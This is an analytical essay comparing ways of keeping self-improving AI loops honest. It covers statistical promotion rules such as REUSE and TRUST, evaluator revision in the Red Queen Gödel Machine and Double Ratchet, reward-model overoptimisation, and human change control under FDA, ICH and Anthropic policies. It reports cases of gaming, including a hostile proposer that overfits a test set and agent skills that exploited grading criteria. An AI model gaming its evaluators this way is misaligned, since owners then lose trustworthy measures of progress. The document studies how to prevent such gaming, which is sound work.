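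Sun and colleagues show that, for a natural class of threshold rules, the bar has to rise at roughly this rate, so its height is not just the product of a cautious proof. They construct a proposer that attaches an irrelevant feature to each small, real improvement. Every promotion then reveals an irrelevant feature that this particular test set happens to favour. After enough promotions, the proposer combines the favoured features into one candidate that has no real advantage but that a rule with too low a bar will promote.

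That proposer never saw a score. It was also designed to be hostile, and the construction uses graded scores instead of pass or fail, so an ordinary agent may do much less damage.

### The forest-cover results and their appendix

On the forest-cover task, REUSE made no false promotions in 60 runs, while the worst rule had a false-promotion rate of 20.7%. The table compares REUSE with three of the other rules, with 30 runs for each size of evaluation set. Final gains are in percentage points, measured on examples that no method had used.

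| Promotion rule | False / all promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain | False / all promotions, 10,000 items | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, no test | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 tests | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

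The equal division is the standard Bonferroni correction. It ignores adaptive dependence, but it also made no false promotions, and with 10,000 items it finished only about 0.3 points behind REUSE. Even the 5% test made only seven false promotions in 60 runs, far fewer than its guarantee allows. On this task, using any test removed most of the false promotions, so the argument for counting histories is still mainly theoretical.

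With 2,000 items, REUSE leads the equal division by a large margin, but the appendix suggests that much of that lead comes from how the two searches differed. REUSE's proposer develops a draft on 20,000 development examples and submits it only when it looks clearly better on those examples. In ten further runs with 2,000 items, REUSE consulted the evaluation set only about four times in 200 rounds, while the other methods consulted it in every round.

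Sun and colleagues ran another version of REUSE that tests one candidate on the held-out set in every round. It again made no false promotions, but promotions fell from 3.2 to 1.0 per run with 2,000 items and from 5.9 to 3.3 with 10,000. The equal division had made 1.3 per run with the smaller set, so REUSE's advantage there seems to come more from submitting rarely than from the test itself. An owner could submit rarely under any promotion rule by exploring on development data and testing only well-developed drafts on the held-out set.

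The final test matters more when the screening is poor. When the researchers cut the development data to 500 examples and let weaker drafts through, the loop made six false promotions in ten runs without the final test. With the test, it rejected all nine submissions that were no better than the incumbent, and none of its 47 promotions were false.

REUSE also adds up the lower bounds from each promotion into a certificate of total progress, which the owner can read but the proposer can't. With 2,000 items, the certificate covered an average of 0.9 points of a true gain of 7.0, while a direct comparison of the final program with the original certified 3.1. With 10,000 items, the certificate covered 2.7 points and the direct comparison 5.3, out of a true gain of 7.2. An owner who has to prove progress to others would want the larger set, even though the program ends up about equally good with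 either.

### When a held-out set is spent

Sun and colleagues derive the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect. If the candidate and the incumbent disagree on a share d of the tasks, and the set has n items, it is about

√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

With α = 0.05, eight candidates a round and disagreement on 10% of tasks, δ in round 1 is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016, and ln(2/δ) is about 7.2. With 10,000 items, the smallest detectable gain is √(0.2 × 7.2 / 10,000), or about 1.2 percentage points.

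Now suppose that the run has reached round 100 with five promotions. The divisor has four parts:

- t(t+1) is 100 × 101 = 10,100.
- (p+1)(p+2) is 6 × 7 = 42.
- C(99, 5), the number of ways to place five promotions among 99 rounds, is 71,523,144.
- K^(p+1) is 8^6 = 262,144.

Dividing 0.05 by the product of these gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−21. The formula uses the logarithm of δ, so even a value this small makes ln(2/δ) only 47.2. The smallest detectable gain is √(0.2 × 47.2 / 10,000), or about 3.1 points.

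| State of the run | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 items | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Round 100, no promotions | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Round 100, five promotions | 3.1 points | 6.9 points |

Promotions use up the set much faster than rejections do. Ninety-nine rejections in a row raise the bar from 1.2 to 1.8 points, and replacing five of them with promotions raises it to 3.1. The number of candidates matters too. If the proposer uses development data to pick one candidate per round, so that K is 1, the last row falls to 2.6 and 5.9 points.

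An owner can turn the formula into a replacement rule. Before the run, the owner chooses the smallest gain worth detecting and estimates the disagreement rate from development data. The owner then retires the set when the formula's result first exceeds that gain. With 10,000 items, eight candidates a round and a minimum gain of 3 points, the owner would retire the set in round 74 of a run with five promotions. With a minimum gain of 2 points, the owner would retire it in round 32 of a run with a single promotion.

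The rule depends only on the round number, the number of promotions and figures fixed beforehand, so nobody has to judge whether the set is stale, and nobody can retire it because a favoured candidate has just failed. The rule applies only to items with known answers, because replacing an AI judge raises other problems.

Sun and colleagues did not test periodically refreshed sets, which they leave to future work. Their proof still applies to a new set if the owner draws it independently of everything that came before, but each set needs its own error allowance. An owner who expects to use five sets and wants 95% confidence in the whole run could give each set an allowance of 1%. The retired items can join the development data, where the proposer can study them.

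Small tests can detect only large differences. With five promotions in 100 rounds, even a 2,000-item test cannot detect a difference of less than about seven points, and many benchmarks are a tenth of that size. The owners of those benchmarks would have to promote very rarely, replace the items very often or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Weaker and stricter guarantees

Corrections for reusing test data can be less strict when candidates resemble each other. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, studied developers who keep updating a machine-learning algorithm after its release. They found the standard correction too cautious when most updates are improvements or are closely related, since near-identical candidates tend to pass or fail together and need little separate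 correction. Their procedures account for these correlations. In experiments, the procedures kept wrongful approvals under control and approved substantially more beneficial updates than earlier methods.

Another way is to limit false promotions rather than try to prevent them all. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of accepted updates that make the system worse by at least a chosen tolerance. It uses a bet like the one in PACE, but the winnings required for promotion change during the run. The error level for each test is a fraction of the remaining error budget, multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far. Accepting an update therefore makes the next one easier to accept, whereas in REUSE it would make the next one harder to accept. This is sensible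 if the aim is to limit the proportion of bad updates, because one bad update raises that proportion less among twenty accepted updates than among two.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. On average, 45.6% of the updates that a greedy rule accepted made the system worse, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average gain, 24.8 points, ahead of the greedy rule and the other statistical rules tested. The systems being updated were working agents with editable prompts, tools and memory, so this result is closer to practice than the forest-cover result.

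TRUST's weak point is how it handles reuse. When a test item may have been used in an earlier round, TRUST requires a larger advantage on that item, and the owner decides how much larger. The guarantee holds only if the true bias from reuse is no greater than this added amount. REUSE doesn't require an estimate of the bias, but it has to hide the scores.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, are stricter about reuse than anyone else here. A harness is everything around a fixed language model, such as its prompts, code and tools. Their theory separates the tasks that the current agent fails from those that it already handles, because an edit that repairs failures can easily break something else. Let Z be the failure rate. If an edit adds L to the overall score through the failed tasks, and changes performance on the others by at most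 c on average, the total gain is at least

L − (1 − Z) × c

The invoice program fails on 30% of invoices. If an edit adds five points to the overall score through those invoices and shifts the scores of the other 70% by at most four points on average, the other invoices can lower the overall score by at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points. The edit therefore gains at least 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 points overall.

Cai and colleagues prove that an update is very probably a real improvement if it passes a test of both quantities that allows for sampling error. They also prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a run, even though later updates depend on earlier ones. But the owner has to collect new reference data after every adoption, because the old records describe the failures of the replaced agent and were already used to choose its successor.

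Even with fresh data, a cautious test can reject useful edits. In an experiment on data-science coding problems, the researchers generated 288 candidate edits and later evaluated the valid ones on separate tasks. About a third of the 288 seemed to meet the target for improvement, but only two had passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks at a time.

Testing also takes more runs as the agent gets better, because the remaining gains are smaller and harder to tell from noise. In the worst case, the number of trial runs that any reliable test needs grows at least in proportion to one over the remaining gap to a perfect score, so halving the gap doubles that minimum. For the researchers' own method, halving the gap roughly quadruples both the number of tasks that suffices and the number of runs on each task, so the total number of runs grows about sixteenfold. A loop that rations its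 test will therefore tend to slow down in its later stages, even if the proposer is still finding real improvements.

### Reliable answers about the wrong tasks

The main objection is that all of these guarantees apply only to the tasks from which the owner drew the test set. If the company's suppliers switch to a new layout, or customers start sending photographs of receipts, REUSE will keep certifying real improvements on last year's post. ZayxShawn states that PACE "cannot certify improvements the dev set cannot see". Cai and colleagues extend their theory to changing tasks by subtracting the accumulated change from the guaranteed gain, but someone has to estimate that change with data from outside the test.

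A faulty scoring script causes the same problem. REUSE would promote, with full confidence, the program that copies the largest number on each invoice, and a larger set would only strengthen the certificate. Cai and colleagues show that if the score never differs from an output's true value by more than e, a gain of g in the score implies a true gain of at least g − 2e. For a pass-or-fail check that is wrong about even one possible output, e is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any true gain.

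Rationing can also make such faults harder to find. An agent that sees only promotion decisions on the held-out set can't report that the script wrongly rejects "1.200,00" there. The owner can look, but if they read the held-out failures and then rewrite the agent's instructions, the set influences the search in a new way and REUSE's guarantee no longer applies. Looking for faults in the development data, which the same script scores, or in retired held-out items is safer, though neither would reveal that customers have started sending receipts.

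## The case for scheduled automatic revision against a fixed reference

A loop cannot reward an improvement that its test does not detect. Once the invoice program gets 196 of its 200 test invoices right, no candidate can get the five more that the promotion rule requires, so the rule will reject every later version, including much better ones. Supporters of scheduled revision conclude that the test should improve along with the system. They would let software write the new test, but it could replace the current one only at scheduled times, and only if it did better on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers.

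Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built a system of this kind, argue in a blog post that a fixed test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". When they kept the evaluator fixed through long searches, progress stalled because the strong candidates looked about equally good. They also see a danger in changing the test, since "improvement" means little if its definition keeps changing. Their compromise, borrowed from teaching, is to keep the standard fixed while the learner works towards it and raise it only afterwards.

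The idea is most useful where nobody can write an answer key. Suppose the invoice company wants its program to write letters disputing wrong charges. An AI judge can grade the letters, but a program that improves for long enough under one judge will come to write whatever that judge scores highly. The company could ask its staff to grade 100 letters and use those grades as the anchor. A new judge could then replace the old one only if its grades matched the staff's more often.

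The anchor also prevents a loop from appearing to improve by choosing easier criteria. *DecoEvo*, a 2026 paper on improving a system and its grading criteria together, warns that this can happen when the loop chooses new criteria by the scores they give the current system. With an anchor, those scores play no part in the choice. The owner also sets the revision dates in advance, as with the replacement of a rationed test set.

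### Reward models and fresh human comparisons

For years, developers of language models have revised their evaluators during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the reward model stays fixed. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each one. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

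Let d be the distance that the language model has moved from its starting point (technically, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two models' outputs differ). If the system writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest, the gold score follows

d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it follows

d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the harm from overoptimisation grows. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

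More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between measured and gold scores. This suggests that a fixed judge becomes less reliable more because of how far the search has optimized against it than because of how capable the system is, although the experiment compared only two sizes. A revision schedule based on the number of search rounds would fit that pattern.

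The formulas don't show how many new labels a refresh needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the earlier work varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

The old reward model learned from an earlier language model's answers, so it now has to score text unlike its training data. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with small open models, again using a large reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

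Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Language models that continued training from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable but left less room for further optimisation.

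Refreshing a judge therefore helps, but with diminishing returns, and it may not undo the old judge's effects. It also needs new labels every round. The newer systems are designed to get a similar benefit from one fixed set of labels.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

Iacob and colleagues released *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* in June 2026 and later revised it, adding experiments with stronger models. The name refers to a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

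The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds agents that do a task, evaluators that grade the results, and a meta-agent that can rewrite any code, including its own, except the scoring and scheduling code. The owner splits each dataset into development (training), held-out (validation) and audit (test) parts. Results on the validation part determine which agents and evaluators win.

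A run goes as follows:

1. The system freezes one evaluator for each kind of work that needs a judge. That evaluator grades everything for one epoch, until the next checkpoint.
2. During the epoch, the system alternates between editing workspaces and testing them. It prefers to edit workspaces whose descendants have done well, because a version with a mediocre score sometimes leads to good ones.
3. Some edits produce new evaluators. The system scores these challengers on the anchor, but they do not yet grade any work.
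4. At the checkpoint, the system compares the incumbent evaluator with the challengers, using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy on the anchor. The highest estimate wins, and the incumbent wins ties.
5. If a challenger wins, the system freezes it for the next epoch and erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.
6. The system re-scores an old workspace only when the search returns to it, and it reuses saved outputs where it can.

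The cautious estimate is lower when evidence is limited. If an evaluator has judged S anchor items correctly and F incorrectly, the estimate is the 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. Someone who began with no opinion about the evaluator's accuracy would now be 95% sure that it is higher than the estimate.

Suppose the company's current letter judge has agreed with the staff on 80 of 100 letters, which gives it an estimate of about 0.73. A challenger that has agreed on 9 of 10 letters has a higher raw score but an estimate of 0.64, so the current judge stays. If the challenger kept up that rate over all 100 letters, its estimate would be 0.84 and it would replace the current judge.

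To decide what to erase, the system records with each score the evaluators that affected it, either by grading the work or by influencing which work the system sampled. Replacing the letter judge would erase the letter grades but keep the results on the 200 invoices, which depend only on the answer key. Iacob and colleagues also reject rescaling the old grades, because that would still mix evidence from two standards.

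Erasing the scores is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' advice to pool data from every round, because the pooled data were labels from the gold model, while the erased scores came from a judge that has since been replaced. The Red Queen system also keeps its trusted labels throughout.

### The guarantee and the cost of re-scoring

Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the exact score. The winner of a checkpoint then satisfies

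Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The factor of two allows for errors in both estimates. If η is three points, the incumbent's estimate could be three points too low and the challenger's three too high, so a challenger up to six points worse could still win. Such losses could in principle recur at later checkpoints. If the system instead tests every contender on the whole anchor, η is zero and each replacement is a strict improvement. With 100 equally weighted items, there can then be at most 100 replacements.

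Q measures only accuracy on the anchor items, so the inequality doesn't show how well the new evaluator will judge the work the loop produces next, which may be quite different from those items.

The exponential timetable limits how much re-scoring the system has to do. Each time the evaluator is replaced, the system may have to re-score everything the old one graded, so frequent replacements late in a run would add a lot of work. The main experiments had a budget of 12,288 evaluations and checkpoints at powers of two, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations. Even if the evaluator changed at every checkpoint and the system re-scored every earlier result each time, the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 re-scorings.

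If each checkpoint comes ρ times as late as the one before, a run of B evaluations re-scores at most ρB/(ρ − 1) results. For ρ = 2 the bound is 2B, so doubling the length of the run only doubles it. A checkpoint every 100 evaluations would raise the bound to about 750,000 re-scorings in the same run, and a checkpoint after every evaluation would raise it to more than 75 million.

The timetable can delay fixing a serious fault. If the owner discovers after evaluation 4,200 that the judge is broken, they can't replace it until evaluation 8,192.

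### Results against a frozen evaluator

The main comparison is with HGM-H, a similar search that keeps its evaluators fixed. The table shows how the best agent from each search performed on material that neither search had used.

| Task | Frozen evaluator | Revised evaluator | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks with automatic tests |
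| Polyglot, shorter programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks with automatic tests |
| Scientific papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers, four AI reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, mean score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three AI graders |
| Olympiad proofs with full marks | 45.0% | 48.3% | 20 problems, three AI graders |

The programming gains are small in absolute terms. On DeepSWE, the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% represent 23 and 21 of the 28 tasks, a difference of two. On Polyglot, the difference is three tasks out of 166, although the revised search also used fewer tokens. On both benchmarks, the loop already had reliable tests, and the evolving evaluator was an AI code reviewer that gave a second opinion.

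It is also unclear how much that second opinion helped. The loop replaced its DeepSWE reviewer 11 times, and the reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48. But *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports that every reviewer before the last accepted nearly every patch, including 82% to 100% of those that failed the tests. These reviewers therefore gave the search "almost no signal". The winning program appeared after only three replacements, while one of them was in place.

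The gain may instead have come from trying to build a better reviewer, even though the reviewer's scores were of little use. Most of the accepted code edits changed parts that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so work on one role could improve the other. The winning program also came from a line of edits that had mostly targeted the reviewer or the programmer's working instructions.

The result for scientific papers is stronger. One of the four reviewers on the panel came from the loop, which could have biased the result, but without that reviewer the acceptance rates would still be about 44% and 26%. With roughly the same amount of search, the writer from the revised search reached 38.8% on the full panel. But no human expert judged the papers, so the figures show that the writer did well with a range of AI reviewers, some of which had played no part in its search.

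Proof writing went less well, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. At the lower of the two reported search costs, their prover only tied with the frozen-evaluator baseline. Their best prover had the highest mean score, but a pipeline designed by people got full marks more often (55.0% of the time). Without the loop's own grader on the panel, the best prover's mean score was slightly lower than the human-designed pipeline's, at 4.03 compared with 4.08.

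The same schedule can change the test items instead of the judge. In another experiment, agents designed rewards that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers added wider obstacles to the course after 20 and 50 evaluations. They then asked the resulting agents to design rewards for jumping, which the search had never tested. All five runs with the changing course produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five runs with the original course. People wrote the harder tests in advance, so the loop had no influence over them.

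### What happened when the evaluator or the old scores stayed

The best evidence for the claim that a test becomes a ceiling comes from a control run in which the paper reviewer never changed. By the end, that reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. It judged 78% of the anchor papers correctly, compared with 95% for the reviewer from the full system, though the 95% figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

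Another control replaced reviewers but kept the scores that the old ones had given. The ranking of the archive hardly changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. Replacements also stopped as outdated scores piled up, and the search kept going back to the same workspaces. When the old scores were erased instead, the rankings changed much more and never returned to the old order.

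This shows that erasure gives a new evaluator real influence over the search, but not that the influence led to better results. The reviewer from the run without erasure was right about 92.9% of the anchor papers, well within the margin of error of the full system's 95%. The writers' scores don't show whether the results improved either, because each run used its own reviewer to score them.

The proof experiments are just as hard to interpret. The full system's grader agreed with human grades on 67.3% of items. In one control, the loop could edit its graders but never use a new one to steer the search, and the best of them reached 65.7%. Another control that also never replaced the grader steering the search reached only 56.0%. The two controls differ by 9.7 points, while the full system beats the better one by only 1.6, and all the margins of error are around ten points. Much of the improvement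 may come from letting the loop write new graders, whether or not they are then used to steer the search.

### Correcting leniency towards AI-written papers

The reviewer from the frozen-evaluator search accepted 45% of the human-written papers in the test set but 64% to 86% of the papers written by the loops' agents. The anchor could not reveal this bias because it contained only human-written papers.

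The researchers used an epoch boundary to correct it. Whenever a new reviewer took over, the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted became an adversarial pool, and the next comparison of reviewers rewarded those that rejected them. The score for a reviewer was

½ × accuracy on good papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

A reviewer that rejected everything would score only 0.5, which discourages the simplest way to exploit the pool. The reviewer that the search finally selected accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the system's own writers.

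The two rates now match, but the standard is also harsher. Half of the human papers in the test set had actually been accepted, so accepting only 32% means rejecting many good ones. Accuracy on the human papers fell to 80%, compared with 84% for the system's earlier reviewers and 88% for the reviewer from the frozen-evaluator search.

The pool also rests on the assumption that a good reviewer would reject every AI-written paper the old reviewer accepted. Some of those papers may have deserved acceptance, and a reviewer that correctly accepted them would lose points. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI and human papers are equally good, and no human judged whether they were.

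In the terms used for amendments, changing the pool redefines the test, whereas a replacement that only agrees better with the same labels does not. The redefinition weakens the formal guarantee. If δ is the most that the change of pool can alter any reviewer's score, the new reviewer's score under the new criterion is at least the old reviewer's score under the old criterion minus (2η + δ). The pool counts for a quarter of the score, so δ is at most 0.25.

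### Metrics built from small detectors

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revises a different kind of evaluator. Its system, Double Ratchet, improves an agent's skills alongside the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one flaw in the agent's output. For the dispute letters, one detector might look for a missing invoice number and another for a threat that the company would never carry out. People can read such a metric and see why a letter lost points, which is much harder with a single overall verdict from an AI judge.

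The loop adds, changes and retires detectors using three sources of evidence:

- A reference set of ten items with trusted labels, which the combined metric should match.
- A large number of unlabelled outputs, on which the metric should fit a consensus.
- A second anchor that the loop never reads, which serves as an audit.

An anchor of ten items is very small. If the labels are yes or no, a detector that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, and a search through 1,000 such detectors has a 62% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The consensus and the unread anchor have to compensate for its small size.

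The researchers compared Double Ratchet with the same skill-improving loop driven by correct answers or, where none existed, by the best available grading criteria. On programming, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of that loop's improvement on held-out tasks. This comparison is more demanding than one against an unimproved agent, because it measures how much a loop loses by having to build its own metric.

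When the researchers removed the safeguards tied to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer distinguished anything useful. It did not collapse when they removed the process for retiring and replacing detectors. The few trusted labels mattered more than the process for revising the metric.

Those labels did not prevent gaming. In report writing, the agent's new skills exploited the grading criteria, and only an independent judge outside the loop noticed. One detector fixed the fault, and another judge then preferred the new reports to the original agent's in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. The researchers treat such failures as normal and argue for a design that expects them. On their own evidence, though, a fixed reference was not enough, and someone or something outside the loop also had to check the result.

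### The limits of an anchor

Checking an evaluator against an anchor moves the limit on improvement from the test to the anchor's labels. Iacob and colleagues write that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but confines them to the distinctions it already makes. If the company's staff never noticed whether a letter cited the right clause of the contract, a judge that checked for this would score no better against the anchor and could score worse.

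Their answer is to add other objectives, "with the anchor demoted from target to guardrail". The adversarial pool was their first attempt at this. But somebody has to choose these additions, and the more weight they carry, the less the anchor affects the result. Whoever is allowed to change the anchor itself can also steer every later test.

A fixed anchor becomes less reliable with reuse, like any other held-out set. On DeepSWE, the loop chose its reviewers 11 times using the same 114 validation examples, each time from the challengers the search had produced. The cautious estimate protects against a lucky score from one challenger, but picking the best of many still favours lucky ones. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* includes a guarantee for repeated selections, which assumes that each estimate is too high at most 5% of the time, even for a challenger picked as the best of many. For 11 selections,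 the chance that all the estimates hold is then at least 1 − 11 × 0.05, or 45%. The system could apply a correction for reuse, such as the one in REUSE, but the published version does not.

An owner could replace the anchor with fresh labels, as the RLHF developers do, and include recent outputs from the loop. That would also help with biases like the one towards AI-written papers, which an anchor of human papers could never reveal. But each refresh would take human time, and the owner could no longer claim that all the evaluators had to pass the same test.

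Some owners have no labels. *Verify by Doing* adapted the Red Queen method for this case by replacing its labelled anchor with whatever the agents could observe while doing a task. On 600 office-automation tasks, the adapted method passed 33.7%, compared with 31.8% for a search that did not evolve its evaluators. On 97 banking tasks, both passed 41.2%. A search given the benchmark's real scores passed 42.6% of the office tasks and 56.4% of the banking tasks. The runs lasted only three rounds for each task, so they are not a fair trial of the full system, but they suggest that revising an evaluator recovers only a little of the performance lost by not having a trusted reference.

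In other areas, people disagree too much for their labels to serve as an anchor. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, studied emotional support, where they estimate the correlation between human raters at about 0.45. Their evaluator writes new criteria and keeps a change only if it raises the product of four qualities: how well the criteria separate models, how stable the scores are, whether the criteria carry over to new situations, and how little they overlap. Because the qualities are multiplied, a change that drives any of them to zero is rejected. The evaluator grew from seven criteria to 11, then stopped adding more under its own stopping rule.

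Five families of AI judges largely agreed on the resulting rankings of models, but the scores matched people's own ratings less closely. On real support conversations, the correlation was about 0.40, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues say their checks do not replace a trial in which people use the same criteria.

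## The case for human change control

Somebody can still change a fixed anchor, along with the items, the scoring script and the promotion rule. Supporters of human change control treat all of these as controlled documents. A test changes only after a recorded request, an assessment of what the change would affect, and approval by someone other than the requester. Each changed test gets a new version number.

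One argument for human change control is that software can't settle some of the questions. The accounts department has to decide whether "amount due" includes a late fee, because the invoice company can't determine this from any anchor. The other argument is about incentives. An approver doesn't need to know the test better than the agent or the engineer does, as long as the approver gains nothing from a higher score. An agent that finds the script rejecting "1.200,00" can then report the fault but not act on it.

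The evidence for human change control comes mostly from other fields, such as engineering, medical devices and clinical trials, and from the safety policies of AI companies. It shows how human approval works and where people bypass it, but it doesn't compare improvement loops with and without human approval.

### Baselines, boards and audits

Engineers have controlled changes this way for decades, because a small change to one part of an aircraft can make another part fail. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* calls the practice configuration management. It starts from a baseline, an approved description of the product that nobody may change informally. For an automated improvement loop, the baseline would include the test items, the answer key, the scoring code and the promotion rule.

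Anyone who wants to alter the baseline files a change request. Specialists assess how the change would affect cost, schedule, safety and connected parts, and a change board approves or rejects it. Minor changes usually go through a shorter process. Staff record each decision so they can later tell which version was in force on any date.

An audit then compares the product with its documents. This catches changes that nobody requested, such as the linter's repeated resets of a learning rate in the autoresearch run. A loop can automate much of this by checking before each round that the scoring files match the approved copies.

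Most organisations also let a named person act at once in an emergency and send the paperwork to the board afterwards. Their change requests include a rollback plan, which explains how to restore the previous version if the change goes wrong.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI want to retrain their software often, but regulators can't review every new version. In the United States, a maker generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter the device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA lets makers avoid some of these submissions by describing the changes in advance, under the current rules in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined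 Change Control Plan* (2025).

As the FDA (2024) set out in an earlier version, such a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each one. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

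The agency reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release any listed change that passes the agreed tests, without a new application.

Suppose a hypothetical program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two more scanner models if the new version still catches at least 92% of strokes in a separate set of scans. The maker may then release a retrained version that catches 93%, but not one that catches 90%. Lowering the pass mark to 90% would generally require a new submission. Using the program to look for tumours would also require one, because a plan can't extend a device to a new intended use.

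The plan therefore lets the maker change the device, while the test for each change stays as approved. In a loop, the candidates correspond to the device changes and the evaluator to the protocol. The FDA's approach is a good precedent for letting a loop promote candidates without a meeting each time. It is a much weaker precedent for letting anyone amend the evaluator without a meeting, except where the protocol itself says how to collect fresh test data.

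### Amending a trial before anyone knows who is winning

Clinical trials are a closer parallel, because their organisers sometimes have to change the measurement while results are arriving. Drug regulators and companies agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The most relevant here are E9, the 1998 guideline on trial statistics, and E6(R3), the 2025 revision of the guideline on good clinical practice.

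In a blinded trial, the patients and doctors don't know who is receiving the drug. The sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, can therefore look at the pooled data without learning whether the drug works. Under E9, the sponsor may review the blinded data after the last patient has finished and settle the remaining details of the analysis. If the review changes a principal feature of the protocol, the sponsor has to write an amendment. The sponsor also records when it finalised the analysis plan and when it broke the blind, so that readers can check which came first.

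Sometimes somebody has to see the unblinded results early, for example in case the drug is killing people. E9 gives this job to an independent data monitoring committee, which recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial, while the people running it stay blinded. Ethics committees review protocol amendments before they take effect, but a doctor may depart from the protocol at once to remove an immediate hazard to a patient.

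An invoice company could copy much of this. The person who rules on a disputed answer would see the invoice and the answer, but not which version of the program produced it, and someone else would hold the scores. This would reduce the opportunity to favour a candidate version, a serious concern given the trials in which researchers switched the main outcome after seeing results.

The comparison fails because a trial is unblinded once, at the end, while the people running a loop learn something every time a promotion is announced. By round 140, they all know which kinds of edit have been succeeding. Blinding can hide how an amendment would affect particular versions, but an engineer who wrote half the edits can often guess.

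### How AI developers amend their own safety tests

The largest AI developers publish policies that define which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections it would then need. These policies work like promotion rules for whole models, and the companies that write them want their models to pass.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states how it can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish each new version by the date it takes effect and log the differences. The process has changed little since 2023, when *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* already required board approval after consulting the Trust.

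Anthropic's board approves the policy but no longer approves the tests in advance. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, replaced fixed evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that it replaced the autonomy tests named in its old policy because it believed the new ones were better, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first. It also finished one set of evaluations three days late. Version 2.0 of the policy removed the ambiguity and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Both changes may well have been improvements, but in each case the company departed from the rule, or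 arguably did, before relaxing it.

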